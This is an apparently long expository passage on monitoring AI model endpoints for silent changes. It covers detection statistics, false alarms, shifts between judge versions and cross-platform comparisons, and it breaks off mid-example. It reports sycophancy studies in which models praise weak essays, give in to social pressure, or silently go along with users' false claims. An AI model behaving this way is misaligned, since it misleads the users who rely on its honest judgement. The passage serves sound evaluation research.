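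Providers have since disclosed several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 that made the model noticeably more eager to please. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. An evaluator who ran the essay test on ChatGPT that weekend would have measured a version that soon disappeared. Willison (2025), in a blog post of the same title about OpenAI's account, notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) report in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that xAI's Grok ran with an altered system prompt on three occasions in the same year. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third.

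Users of Anthropic's Claude models began to report worse answers in August 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs. According to The Decoder, some requests went to the wrong servers, some output contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the problem at first looked like normal variation in performance. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

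*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bugs affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Such a fault is hard to find with a benchmark. If accuracy on the affected requests had been 20 points lower (an invented figure), overall accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points. That is less than the standard deviation of the difference between two identical runs in the first section's example of a 100-question test, which was 3.9 points.

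In 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* disclosed three changes to the software around the model in Claude Code, its programming agent:

| Change | Period | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Users said the agent seemed less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
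| A system prompt instruction to keep replies short | 16 to 20 April | A 3 per cent drop on one evaluation |

Anthropic says the API was unaffected, so an evaluator who monitored only the API would not have detected the problems. Someone who tested Claude Code in a new session each time would have missed the bug that appeared after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's internal evaluations also did not reproduce the problems at first, and the instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of testing before release.

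### Four ways to look for a change

An evaluator can detect a change by comparing a reference sample of replies with a later sample. If the weights are public, she can collect the reference from a copy she runs herself. For a closed model, she has to collect it from the endpoint, so the comparison can show that the endpoint has changed since then, but not that it originally served the advertised model.

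| Method | Access needed | Requests | Statistic | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated benchmark questions | Text and a scorer | 100 multiple-choice questions | Average absolute change in accuracy per question | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 25 prompts, with replies of 50 tokens | Distance between two sets of replies | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | The letter "x", with a reply of one token | Average absolute change in log probability | $0.14 |
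| Border inputs | Text, at the lowest temperature | Five very short prompts, with replies of one token | Change in how often each token appears | $2.20 |

The costs come from the two papers by Chauvin and colleagues and assume hourly requests at GPT-4.1 prices. They are not quite comparable. The token counts imply that the first three figures cover one reply to each prompt every hour, so collecting ten new replies takes ten hours. The figure for border inputs covers three replies to each of the five prompts every hour. Collecting ten new replies an hour would cost about $1.40 a year with log probability tracking and $3,300 with the benchmark questions.

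An evaluator can send the same benchmark questions on a schedule and compare the accuracy on each question over time. The results measure something people care about, such as medical knowledge. But the method is expensive because each reply is scored only as right or wrong, and it misses changes that don't affect those scores. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

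### Comparing whole replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the replies, with no need for correct answers. The evaluator collects about ten replies to each of 25 prompts at a temperature of 1, both for the reference and for the later period. For any two replies to the same prompt, a function *k* counts the positions at which they have the same token, or the same character if the endpoint returns only text. The distance between the two sets is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD):

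MMD = E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] + E[*k*(*z*, *z*′)] − 2E[*k*(*y*, *z*)]

Here *y* and *y*′ are two reference replies, and *z* and *z*′ are two later ones. Suppose two reference replies match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two later replies at 14, and a reference reply and a later one at 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If nothing had changed, the three averages would differ only by sampling error, and the distance would be close to zero. To check whether 6 is unusual, the evaluator shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and counts how often the shuffled sets are at least as far apart.

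In simulations with open-weight models, Gao and colleagues tested whether they could detect quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money, and watermarks, which are statistical patterns in the text that let a provider recognise it later. At a 5 per cent significance level, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4 per cent. The chance was much lower when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

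They then compared 31 commercial endpoints, which served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with the weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of those weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. One endpoint was about as far from Meta's version of the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the researchers disclose that Liang co-founded the company. They also say that they did not share the work with any of the providers before publication.

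A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method on unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and found that one service's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed from OpenAI's. It warns that the test covers only the sampled replies and cannot certify that a service is faithful. The test can also miss a difference, because two different distributions can have a distance of zero when *k* only counts matching positions.

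### Log probability tracking

If an endpoint returns log probabilities, the evaluator needs far less text. When Chauvin and colleagues sent requests to the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, 23 per cent returned log probabilities. Their method has six steps:

1. Send the letter "x" and ask for one token of output, with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. Depending on the provider, the list contains between 5 and 20 tokens.
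2. Repeat the request *N* times in each of the two periods.
3. If a token is missing from one of the lists, give it the lowest log probability in that list.
4. Average the log probability of each token within each period.
5. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, and average these differences over all *m* tokens.
6. Shuffle the replies between the periods many times to obtain a *p*-value.

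With *ā*ᵢ(1) and *ā*ᵢ(2) as the two averages for token *i*, the statistic is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*ā*ᵢ(1) − *ā*ᵢ(2)|

The averages are necessary because log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, for the reasons given in the third section. An invented example with two tokens and four replies in each period shows the calculation:

| | First period | Second period | Averages | Difference |
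|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.50, −0.51, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.51 and −0.60 | 0.09 |
| Token B | −1.18, −1.19, −1.19, −1.20 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.05, −1.06 | −1.19 and −1.05 | 0.14 |

*S* is the average of 0.09 and 0.14, or 0.115. There are 70 ways to divide eight replies into two groups of four. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give a value this large, so the *p*-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three replies in each period, the *p*-value could never fall below 2/20, or 0.10.

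In this example, the probability of token A falls from about 0.60 to 0.55. An evaluator who saw only the sampled tokens would need about 1,500 replies from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that fall at the 5 per cent significance level. One token of output is usually enough because retraining or quantising a model tends to change all of its weights, which affects even its reply to "x".

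To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They trained some copies further on between 1 and 512 conversations, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. They then compared each copy with its original, using ten replies per prompt from each, and measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

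| Method | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864 to 0.958 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802 to 0.944 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612 to 0.731 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap considerably, so tracking's clearer advantage is that it costs over 2,000 times less. It was also better at detecting the smallest changes, down to a single step of training. The low score for Model Equality Testing is consistent with the earlier figure of 77.4 per cent, because many of these alterations were much slighter than quantisation or a watermark. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a form of training that uses fewer computing resources and makes much smaller adjustments to the model.

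Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 involved open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. There was no independent record of what had changed, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were genuine or how many changes the method missed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

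Providers can make the method harder to use. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, but not through its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the "x" requests and return stored answers. Changes that appear only later in a reply, such as a stronger tendency to stop early, may not affect the first token.

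### Border inputs

The 2026 paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes a method for endpoints that return only text. It relies on *border inputs*, prompts for which two possible next tokens are almost equally likely. Suppose that the raw scores of two tokens differ by *g*. By the formula in the first section, the model then chooses the token with the higher score with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*g*/*T*))

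If a small update raises *g* from 0 to 0.01, *p* rises from 0.5 to only 0.5025 at a temperature of 1, but to 0.99995 at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a prompt that used to produce each of the two tokens half the time now produces the same one on almost every request. If *g* had already been 1, the model would have chosen the same token before and after the update at that temperature, and the evaluator would not have detected the change.

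Exact ties between the most likely tokens should almost never occur, but rounding and serving noise make it possible to find border inputs, where the top token varies between runs. The evaluator sends many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that don't always return the same token. She then sends each of these 50 times to measure how often each token appears. Later, she sends them again and compares the frequencies.

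The simplest rule is to report a change if any token appears in one sample and not in the other. If two tokens are still equally likely and the evaluator collects only three later replies, all three will be the same in a quarter of cases, and the evaluator will report a change that never happened. With ten later replies, that risk falls to 0.2 per cent. To keep costs down, Chauvin and colleagues used three replies but averaged over five prompts. They measured the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' frequencies in the two samples. If a prompt goes from an even split between two tokens to a single one of them, the distance is 0.5.

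On altered copies of nine small models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, a temperature-zero version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.88 for $67. In a survey of 131 inexpensive commercial endpoints, between 73 and 78 per cent had at least one border input, depending on how thoroughly the researchers searched. The method is less suitable for reasoning models. Some must produce reasoning before they answer, which costs more, and two endpoints hid the reasoning, so the first token was not visible.

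An earlier trial monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched Together AI's announcement that it had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to an entirely different model. That match is better evidence than anything from the larger field test of log probabilities, but it is a single case, and replacing a whole model is about the easiest change to detect. The trial counted a change only if the distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. It might therefore have missed an update like the one OpenAI began to withdraw from ChatGPT after three days.

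### False alarms

An evaluator who tests an endpoint every hour and reports a change whenever the *p*-value is below 0.05 will get an average of 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 false alarms a day, or 438 a year, even if nothing changes. With the 189 endpoints of the field test, it would be about 227 a day. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, so there would be hundreds of false alarms for every genuine one. If each test reuses most of the previous test's replies, the average is still 1.2 a day per endpoint, but the false alarms come in clusters, which makes them more convincing.

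The evaluator can account for this with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year at 5 per cent, she would need a threshold of 0.05/8,760, or about 0.0000057, for each hourly test. Gao and colleagues used the same method to combine the results from three sets of prompts. The correction remains valid when the tests share data, but is then stricter than necessary.

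Such a low threshold can make a shuffling test useless. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 replies into two groups of ten, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 2/184,756, or about 0.000011. This is above the threshold, so the evaluator would never get an alarm, whatever the provider did. She would need at least eleven replies in each period and several hundred thousand shuffles. Testing less often may be more practical. One test a day at a threshold of 0.001 gives a false alarm about once in three years. She could also repeat each positive test with new replies and report a change only if both were positive. With independent hourly tests at the 5 per cent level, this would reduce false alarms from 1.2 to 0.06 a day.

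All of these figures rest on the assumption that replies from the two periods are interchangeable if the platform has not changed. Changes in server load or a date in the system prompt can break this assumption. The *p*-values will then be too small, and the corrected threshold will not keep false alarms to the stated rate. Before relying on her test, the evaluator should run it over several ordinary weeks and check how often it gives an alarm.

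For their field test, Chauvin and colleagues used thresholds on *S* instead of *p*-values. Every hour, they calculated *S* from two neighbouring sets of 24 replies. They reported a change only if *S* was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' log probabilities moved by 1 on average, which multiplies or divides a probability by about 2.7. This strict rule probably prevented most false alarms, but it must also have missed many small changes. The controlled test, which could detect a single step of training, is therefore a poor guide to the field test's sensitivity.

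A sequential test is designed for data that arrive continuously. Chauvin and colleagues suggest one, the cumulative sum or CUSUM chart that Page introduced in 1954, but did not try it. In its simplest form, the evaluator expresses each hour's reading *x*ₜ as the number of standard deviations above its normal average, and keeps a running total:

*C*ₜ = max(0, *C*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − 0.5)

Readings of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. None of these readings is remarkable alone, but the total keeps growing if readings stay high and returns to zero if they do not. The evaluator reports a change when the total passes a limit. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a limit of about 7.2 gives one false alarm a year on average, and the evaluator detects a lasting increase of one standard deviation after about 15 hours. Checking each reading separately would require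 a limit of 3.7 standard deviations for the same false alarm rate, and would take about 12 days to detect the same increase. To detect decreases as well, the evaluator needs a second total, which roughly doubles the false alarms.

### What an alarm leaves open

A genuine alarm shows that the replies to the monitoring prompts have changed, but not why. Log probability tracking cannot distinguish new weights from new serving software. To look for the cause, the evaluator can check the provider's changelog, see whether the returned model name or fingerprint changed at the same time, and send the same prompts to another region or another provider of the same model. If the replies changed in only one region, the provider probably didn't change the weights everywhere. Several causes may also overlap. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, and together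 they looked like one broad but inconsistent decline.

The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared pairs of endpoints or models, the distance between the two accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems. Some pairs produced very different text although both members failed nearly every problem. In one of the 37 suspected changes in the log probability study, the returned tokens changed but the probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the provider converted text to tokens.

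To find out whether a change matters, the evaluator has to measure the quantity she cares about before and after the change and compare the difference with an equivalence band. If the quantity is a score or a count, she may also want to check whether its whole distribution has moved. Žatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for this, even on snapshots that the provider says are fixed. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 30 per cent of replies scored 3 or less in June and 45 per cent did in July, the gap is at least 0.15. Žatuchin's protocol covers only studies of which brands a model recommends, and a company affiliated with him sells a product based on it. The paper also corrects an error in its first version, where one drift test had read a field that counted the word "Research" in each answer.

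Suppose the evaluator who ran the essay test in June had also sent "x" to the endpoint every hour until December, and had received one alarm, in September. She would know roughly when the endpoint changed. To connect that change with the fall from 20 points to 9, she would need essay test results from shortly before and after the alarm, and the cheapest way to get them is to run a small version of the test every week. Flattery could also have changed without any alarm in those six months. For example, if the provider had added an instruction only to conversations about writing, sending "x" would never have triggered it.

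## Comparing results across versions and platforms

An evaluator who knows that an endpoint changed in September may still want to compare results from before and after the change, or find out whether a newer model is better. By then the weights, servers, test software and scorer may all be different.

### Testing a reference model at the same time

Suppose a reference model scores 0.72 on 500 questions in January and 0.69 on the same questions in June, when a new model scores 0.75. The new model's apparent gain over the January result is 0.03, but its concurrent gain, measured against the reference model's June result, is 0.06.

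Treat each score as the sum of a model's own level *a* and an effect *c* of the conditions at the time, such as a strict scorer. Leaving chance aside,

gain over January = (*a*(new) − *a*(ref)) + (*c*(June) − *c*(January))

concurrent gain = *a*(new) − *a*(ref)

The second figure is better if whatever lowered the reference model's score also lowered the new model's score by the same amount. This would be true if the scorer had become stricter and now rejected three more answers per hundred from each model.

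The assumption fails if the provider quantised the reference model in April and its answers got worse. The new model is then 0.06 better than the degraded version, but only 0.03 better than the reference model was in January. A customer choosing between the two endpoints in June would still want the 0.06 figure.

The reference model's score may also have dropped by chance. If a quarter of its marks changed between the two runs, the standard error of the drop is about 0.022, so chance could easily produce a drop of 0.03. If nothing really changed, the best estimate uses the average of both reference runs, 0.705, which gives a gain of 0.045.

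Using several reference models helps to distinguish these cases. If the scores of all three fall by about 0.03, the scorer or the test software probably changed, but if only one falls, the cause is more likely to be that model or its endpoint. At least one reference should be an open-weight model that the evaluator hosts herself, with a hash to confirm that the file hasn't changed. A self-hosted model won't reveal problems on the provider's servers, so she also needs a reference on the same platform as the new model, and should alternate requests between that reference and the new model.

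### Marking stored answers with old and new judges

An evaluator who saved the January answers can measure the scorer's contribution directly by having both scorers mark both sets of answers. These results for the reference model are invented:

| Reference model's answers | January scorer | June scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Saved in January | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Collected in June | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Both sets of answers score 0.02 lower with the June scorer, and the June answers score 0.01 lower than the other set with either scorer. The stricter scorer therefore accounts for two thirds of the 0.03 fall, and the change in answers accounts for the rest. If the June scorer had lowered one set's score by 0.02 and the other's by 0.05, no single correction would work for both.

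This comparison is fairly precise because both scorers mark the same answers. If they disagree on 8 per cent of 500 answers, the standard error of the 0.02 difference between their scores is about 0.013. The evaluator should also include the new model's answers, since changing the scorer can affect models differently.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) used stored material to compare old and new versions of three open-weight judges. The judges scored machine-learning research proposals derived from conference submissions. The last two columns show how much of the top 30 per cent of proposals changed with the new judge, and what share of pairs had tied scores.

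| Change of judge | Shift in average score, in standard deviations | Top 30% changed | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter, but the interval includes zero | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93 per cent of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each one. Its average score does not show this failure. On code reviews, the same version could still distinguish good work from bad.

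Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a new judge can differ from the old one. If it is stricter or more lenient by a constant amount, the evaluator can adjust the scores. If it puts the items in a different order, she has to rescore the old items, because no formula based on the old scores can recover the new order. If it no longer separates good items from bad, she shouldn't use it. They propose making about 200 calls on a fixed set of examples to find out which has happened. They set the thresholds for this check after seeing some of their data, though the check also gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of judges.

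Even the Qwen change, classed as mainly a constant shift, replaced over a third of the selected proposals. Some of this may be noise, since the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. The measured shift also depends on the choice of examples. On examples constructed for the check, the new Gemma judge looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter, almost three times the shift on the ordinary proposals.

A newer version of a judge model can agree less with human markers than the version it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in judges that mark essays. Severity changed in all five, and agreement with human markers clearly changed in four. Agreement improved when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4, then fell by 0.09 to 0.13 on a kappa scale when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. The judges ran on a hosted platform, and what their model names referred to could change, so the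 weights may not be the only cause of these differences.

Replacing one judge with another sometimes makes little difference to the scores. In *Scoring What Matters* (2026), two judges scored 499 stored inputs with a rank correlation of 0.937 and an average absolute difference of 0.34 on a ten-point scale. An evaluator can check for unannounced changes to a judge by adding the same 100 old answers to every new batch and seeing whether their scores change.

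### Judges from different companies

Switching to another company's judge can change the results even more. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models from different companies score managers' answers in 1,946 earnings calls, using the same definitions, scales and instructions. Across 13 measures, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment and 0.32 for integrity.

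The lowest correlation, 0.23, was for the share of specific words, such as names, dates and sums of money. The prompt defined the categories and told the models to count, so a vague definition can't explain all of the disagreement. An ordinary program would probably do a task like this more consistently.

On average, 34 per cent of the variation in scores came from differences between transcripts that the models agreed on, 33 per cent from some models scoring higher in general, and the remaining 32 per cent from models responding differently to particular transcripts. Selecting cases in which the models reported high confidence did not improve agreement.

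The choice of model also affected conclusions about share prices. When Boustanifar and Mansouri related the scores to share returns around the calls, the results for sentiment and uncertainty had the same sign with every model, but their size varied by up to 60 per cent. For other measures, the sign could change. Averaging the scores from all seven models gave a reliability of at least 0.8 on ten of the 13 measures for ranking transcripts, but on only five for the level of the scores. An evaluator who switches from one company's judge to another's partway through a long record therefore shouldn't join the two series without some material scored by both. The study used inexpensive models, and newer, stronger ones reduced the disagreement but didn't remove it.

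Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that a score can change when the judge is replaced because the new judge is more capable, has different biases, or has its replies handled differently by the software. In one experiment, letting two judges debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 0.317. But the software treated an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A, and the researchers had not saved the raw replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

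### Test software and overlap periods

A minor software setting can determine whether a correct answer is marked correct. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, used to give programs written for its SciCode test 60 seconds to run. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* records that the company raised the limit to 300 seconds in September 2026 because slow but correct programs had failed, and that it regraded the results. Without the regrading, models tested after the change would have had an advantage.

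Artificial Analysis's main index went through nine versions between January and November 2026, and the company twice replaced a judge that the judge's provider had deprecated. In August it changed the judges for three tests at once. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores changed by less than a point and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. But the same release updated the tasks and grading software of a fourth test, so these figures don't isolate the effect of changing the judges.

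Public arenas, where users compare models' replies, have similar problems. *compar:IA* (2026) reports that the policy on system prompts changed over time on the French government's arena, and that some providers may have served open-weight models at lower precision without saying so. Votes from different periods may therefore be for different configurations of the same model.

The evaluator can measure such changes by running the old and new versions side by side on several days before retiring a model, judge or piece of software. She should change one component at a time, or at least collect results for each combination, as in the table of scorers and answers above. The three months' notice that OpenAI gave for two of its models is enough time for this if she starts early.

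A researcher can rescore saved answers after a model is retired, but can't ask it anything new. Before it is retired, it is worth asking extra questions whose answers she may need for later comparisons. If a judge model is about to be retired, she should first have it score answers from every model she expects to keep comparing.

Long records need several overlaps, and the errors accumulate. If each change of judge requires a correction with a standard error of 0.01, and the errors are independent, four changes give a total standard error of 0.02. A self-hosted judge that marks a sample from every period avoids this chain of corrections. Artificial Analysis similarly used an open-weight model to play the customer in one of its older tests, partly so that the same version would stay available.

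### Linking tests through common questions

Eventually the questions need replacing, because models answer nearly all of them correctly or have seen them in training. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) notes that replacing them puts old and new scores on different scales, as happened between the first two versions of Hugging Face's leaderboard. Educational testing usually addresses this by keeping some questions, called anchor items, in both versions.

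A simple test-theory model shows how the link works. If θ is a model's ability and *b* a question's difficulty, the probability *p* of a correct answer satisfies

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = θ − *b*

The answers depend only on the difference θ − *b*, so each analysis must choose its own zero, often the average ability of the models tested. Suppose 30 anchor items have an average difficulty of 0.2 in January and −0.1 in June. If the items haven't changed, they look easier because the June models are better on average. Adding 0.3 to every June value puts the June results on the January scale, so a June model's ability of 0.8 becomes 1.1.

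Now suppose six of the 30 anchors have leaked into the June models' training data and so look 1.5 easier. The average June difficulty falls to −0.4, and the evaluator adds 0.6 instead of 0.3 to each June model's ability, making it 0.3 too high on the January scale. If a model has an even chance of answering a question correctly, this error raises its predicted chance from 50 to 57 per cent.

The evaluator can look for leaks by calculating the shift separately for each anchor. Here 24 anchors would shift by about 0.3 and six by about 1.8, so the median would stay near 0.3 while the average doubled. She can drop such outliers under a rule fixed in advance. But if all the anchors have leaked equally, their shifts will be similar and the check will miss the leak. She would then need new, unpublished questions of the same kind to detect it.

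An unusual shift can come from a real change in ability rather than a leak. For example, the June models might have improved by 1.0 at arithmetic and not at all at history. With equal numbers of anchors from each subject, the average shift would be 0.5, which is wrong for both. Dropping the arithmetic questions would hide a real improvement, so it is better to link the two subjects separately.

Models that take both tests can also serve as the link. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the same models to connect different subsets of questions, and argues that the method suits language models particularly well. People may learn from the first test or tire before the second, but a model with fixed weights does neither if each test starts in a new conversation. The method requires access to the same models later, which is another reason to keep open-weight models as references.

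### Assays across vendors and releases

The simplest comparison is to send the same prompts to many models in one period. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) does this with models released over four years by many laboratories. The tests that used an API cost a median of three cents per model at September 2026 prices. Programs scored the one-word replies and the coding runs, and model judges coded the open conversations after their coding was checked against a human coder's.

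| Test | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| "Pick a word" | 44 | 27 answered "serendipity" at least once in four tries |
| A question ending in "right?" | 45 | Effect on agreement ranged from +32 to −32 points |
| Social pressure over four turns | 38 | The oldest third gave in 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 gave in 23% of the time |
| Coding tasks with a shortcut or a false claim | 14 configurations | Some agents always went along silently with the user's false claim, others never did |

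Models from different laboratories continued to converge on the same few answers, and each laboratory's models kept their own style of handling pressure. For instance, Anthropic's models named the user's feelings and offered alternatives more often than the others, and release dates did not explain the difference.

Parikh asked models about 20 decisions with no clearly correct answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, phrasing each both as a neutral question and as a statement followed by "right?". Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?", while newer ones agreed less. The effect on agreement went from +4 to −28 points across GPT models, from +7 to −32 across Claude models and from +16 to −11 across Qwen models.

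All 45 models agreed more often with a statement ending in "maybe?" than with the neutral question, by an average of 19.6 points. The average difference between "maybe?" and "right?" was 25 points. An evaluator who changed this one word between releases could mistake the effect of the wording for a large change in the models. Parikh notes that "maybe?" also weakens the statement, so the difference may not be due only to how confident the user sounds.

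These tests compare old and new models as providers served them in 2026, which keeps conditions similar but doesn't show how the older models behaved when they were new. Newer models also differ in size and training, so release date alone may not explain the trends. The coding results are even less certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along silently in three of six replies with one scaffold and in six of six with another, a difference that chance could easily produce. Parikh recommends adding new scenes to the fixed ones, because public prompts can end up in training data.

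### The same weights on different platforms

Researchers can study the platform's effect separately by using open-weight models, because many providers serve the same published weights. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began comparing these providers' endpoints with its own deployment of the official weights. It tests tool use, difficult academic questions and reasoning over long documents, and reports each endpoint's combined score as a percentage of its own deployment's score.

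Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives results for 15 providers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Ten scored between 97 and 104 per cent of the reference. Google Vertex scored lowest, at 78 per cent, followed by Together AI at 81 per cent. In the August results, some endpoints got 22 per cent of the tool-use tasks right, compared with 37 per cent for the reference, because providers process tool requests differently. For GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, some providers cut replies off before the model had finished reasoning, and the most restrictive endpoints scored half the reference or less on the academic questions.

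Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* counts an endpoint as "within range" if its 95 per cent confidence interval includes the reference score. An endpoint with erratic results therefore passes more easily than a steady one with the same average. An equivalence band would prevent this.

A smaller comparison shows that the prompt can matter as well. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) had two older model families classify the same 1,000 support tickets through Together and then through DeepInfra, which served them at higher precision:

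| Model and prompt | Together | DeepInfra |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, no examples | 0.355 | 0.369 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with examples | 0.447 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3 8B, no examples | 0.378 | 0.319 |
| Llama 3 8B, with examples | 0.255 | 0.409 |

Qwen hardly changed. Llama got worse without examples in the prompt but improved greatly with them, partly because fewer replies were unreadable. The provider and the precision changed together, so the result doesn't show which was responsible.

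A provider may also serve the wrong model. In October 2026, *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) compared one-word answers from 96 endpoints of 13 open models with profiles of 94 known models. The answers from 92 endpoints most resembled the profile of the listed model. One endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, and answered "Gemma 4" when asked which model it was.

In a separate test, 22 of the 96 endpoints differed from other providers' endpoints for the same model, including 18 that had the right identity. The reasoning setting was one cause. Of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 11 used reasoning on at least 99 per cent of requests, three never used it, and one used it on 38 per cent. Some providers also seemed to add text to the prompt, since they billed for more input than others for the same message.

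A self-hosted copy can be faulty too. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an article from the developers of the popular serving program vLLM, describes an attempt to reproduce the tool use of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own endpoint made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error, but the same weights on vLLM at first gave results that the article calls "broken". An evaluator should therefore compare her own copy with the model developer's endpoint before using the copy as a reference. Moonshot publishes tests for this purpose, and Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* recommends including long answers because short benchmarks can miss the damage from quantisation.

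## What behaviour can show about hidden states

An evaluator who has repeated the essay test on several days and found no sign of a platform change can say with some confidence that the endpoint praises weak essays more often when the user claims to have written them. Concluding that the model wants to please its users, as many people would, requires a different kind of evidence because it is a claim about something inside the system.

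| Claim | In the essay test | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The system behaved this way in the tests | Favourable verdicts were 20.4 points more common when the user claimed authorship | A complete record of the requests, replies and scoring rule |
| The system tends to behave this way under stated conditions | The difference would again be between 15 and 25 points | Repeated runs on several days, a suitable sample of questions and wordings, and checks for platform changes |
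| A particular internal state causes the behaviour | The model represents the user as the author, and this raises its verdict | Evidence that changing this state, and nothing else, changes the verdicts |

Better sampling can help an evaluator estimate what tends to happen, but it cannot identify the cause, because many hidden causes could produce the same 20 points. The provider's system prompt might include an instruction to encourage users about their own work. Training on users' ratings might have shifted the weights towards praise. An output filter might soften harsh reviews addressed to the author, or the model might classify someone who shares their own essay as a student and apply a lower standard.

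Behaviour can still rule out some explanations. If the evaluator suspects that the model reacts only to the word "I", she can add a version in which the user says "I found this essay, which a stranger wrote". If the rate of favourable verdicts stays near 21 per cent, the word alone is not the cause. Behaviour can also show that a hidden state exists. An assistant that repeats an invented word from an earlier session must have stored it somewhere, though the evaluator cannot tell from the reply where.

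### Different machines with the same test results

Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, worked out what an experimenter can learn about a device much simpler than an AI model by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs, without looking inside. The device, called a sequential machine, has a finite number of states. Its current state determines its output, and its next state depends only on its current state and the input.

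Take two customer-service machines that receive either a question (Q) or a complaint (C). Machine A has one state and always replies politely. Machine B counts complaints in a row. It is polite while the count is 0, 1 or 2, rude when the count reaches 3, and returns to 0 after any question. An evaluator sends each machine the same eight messages:

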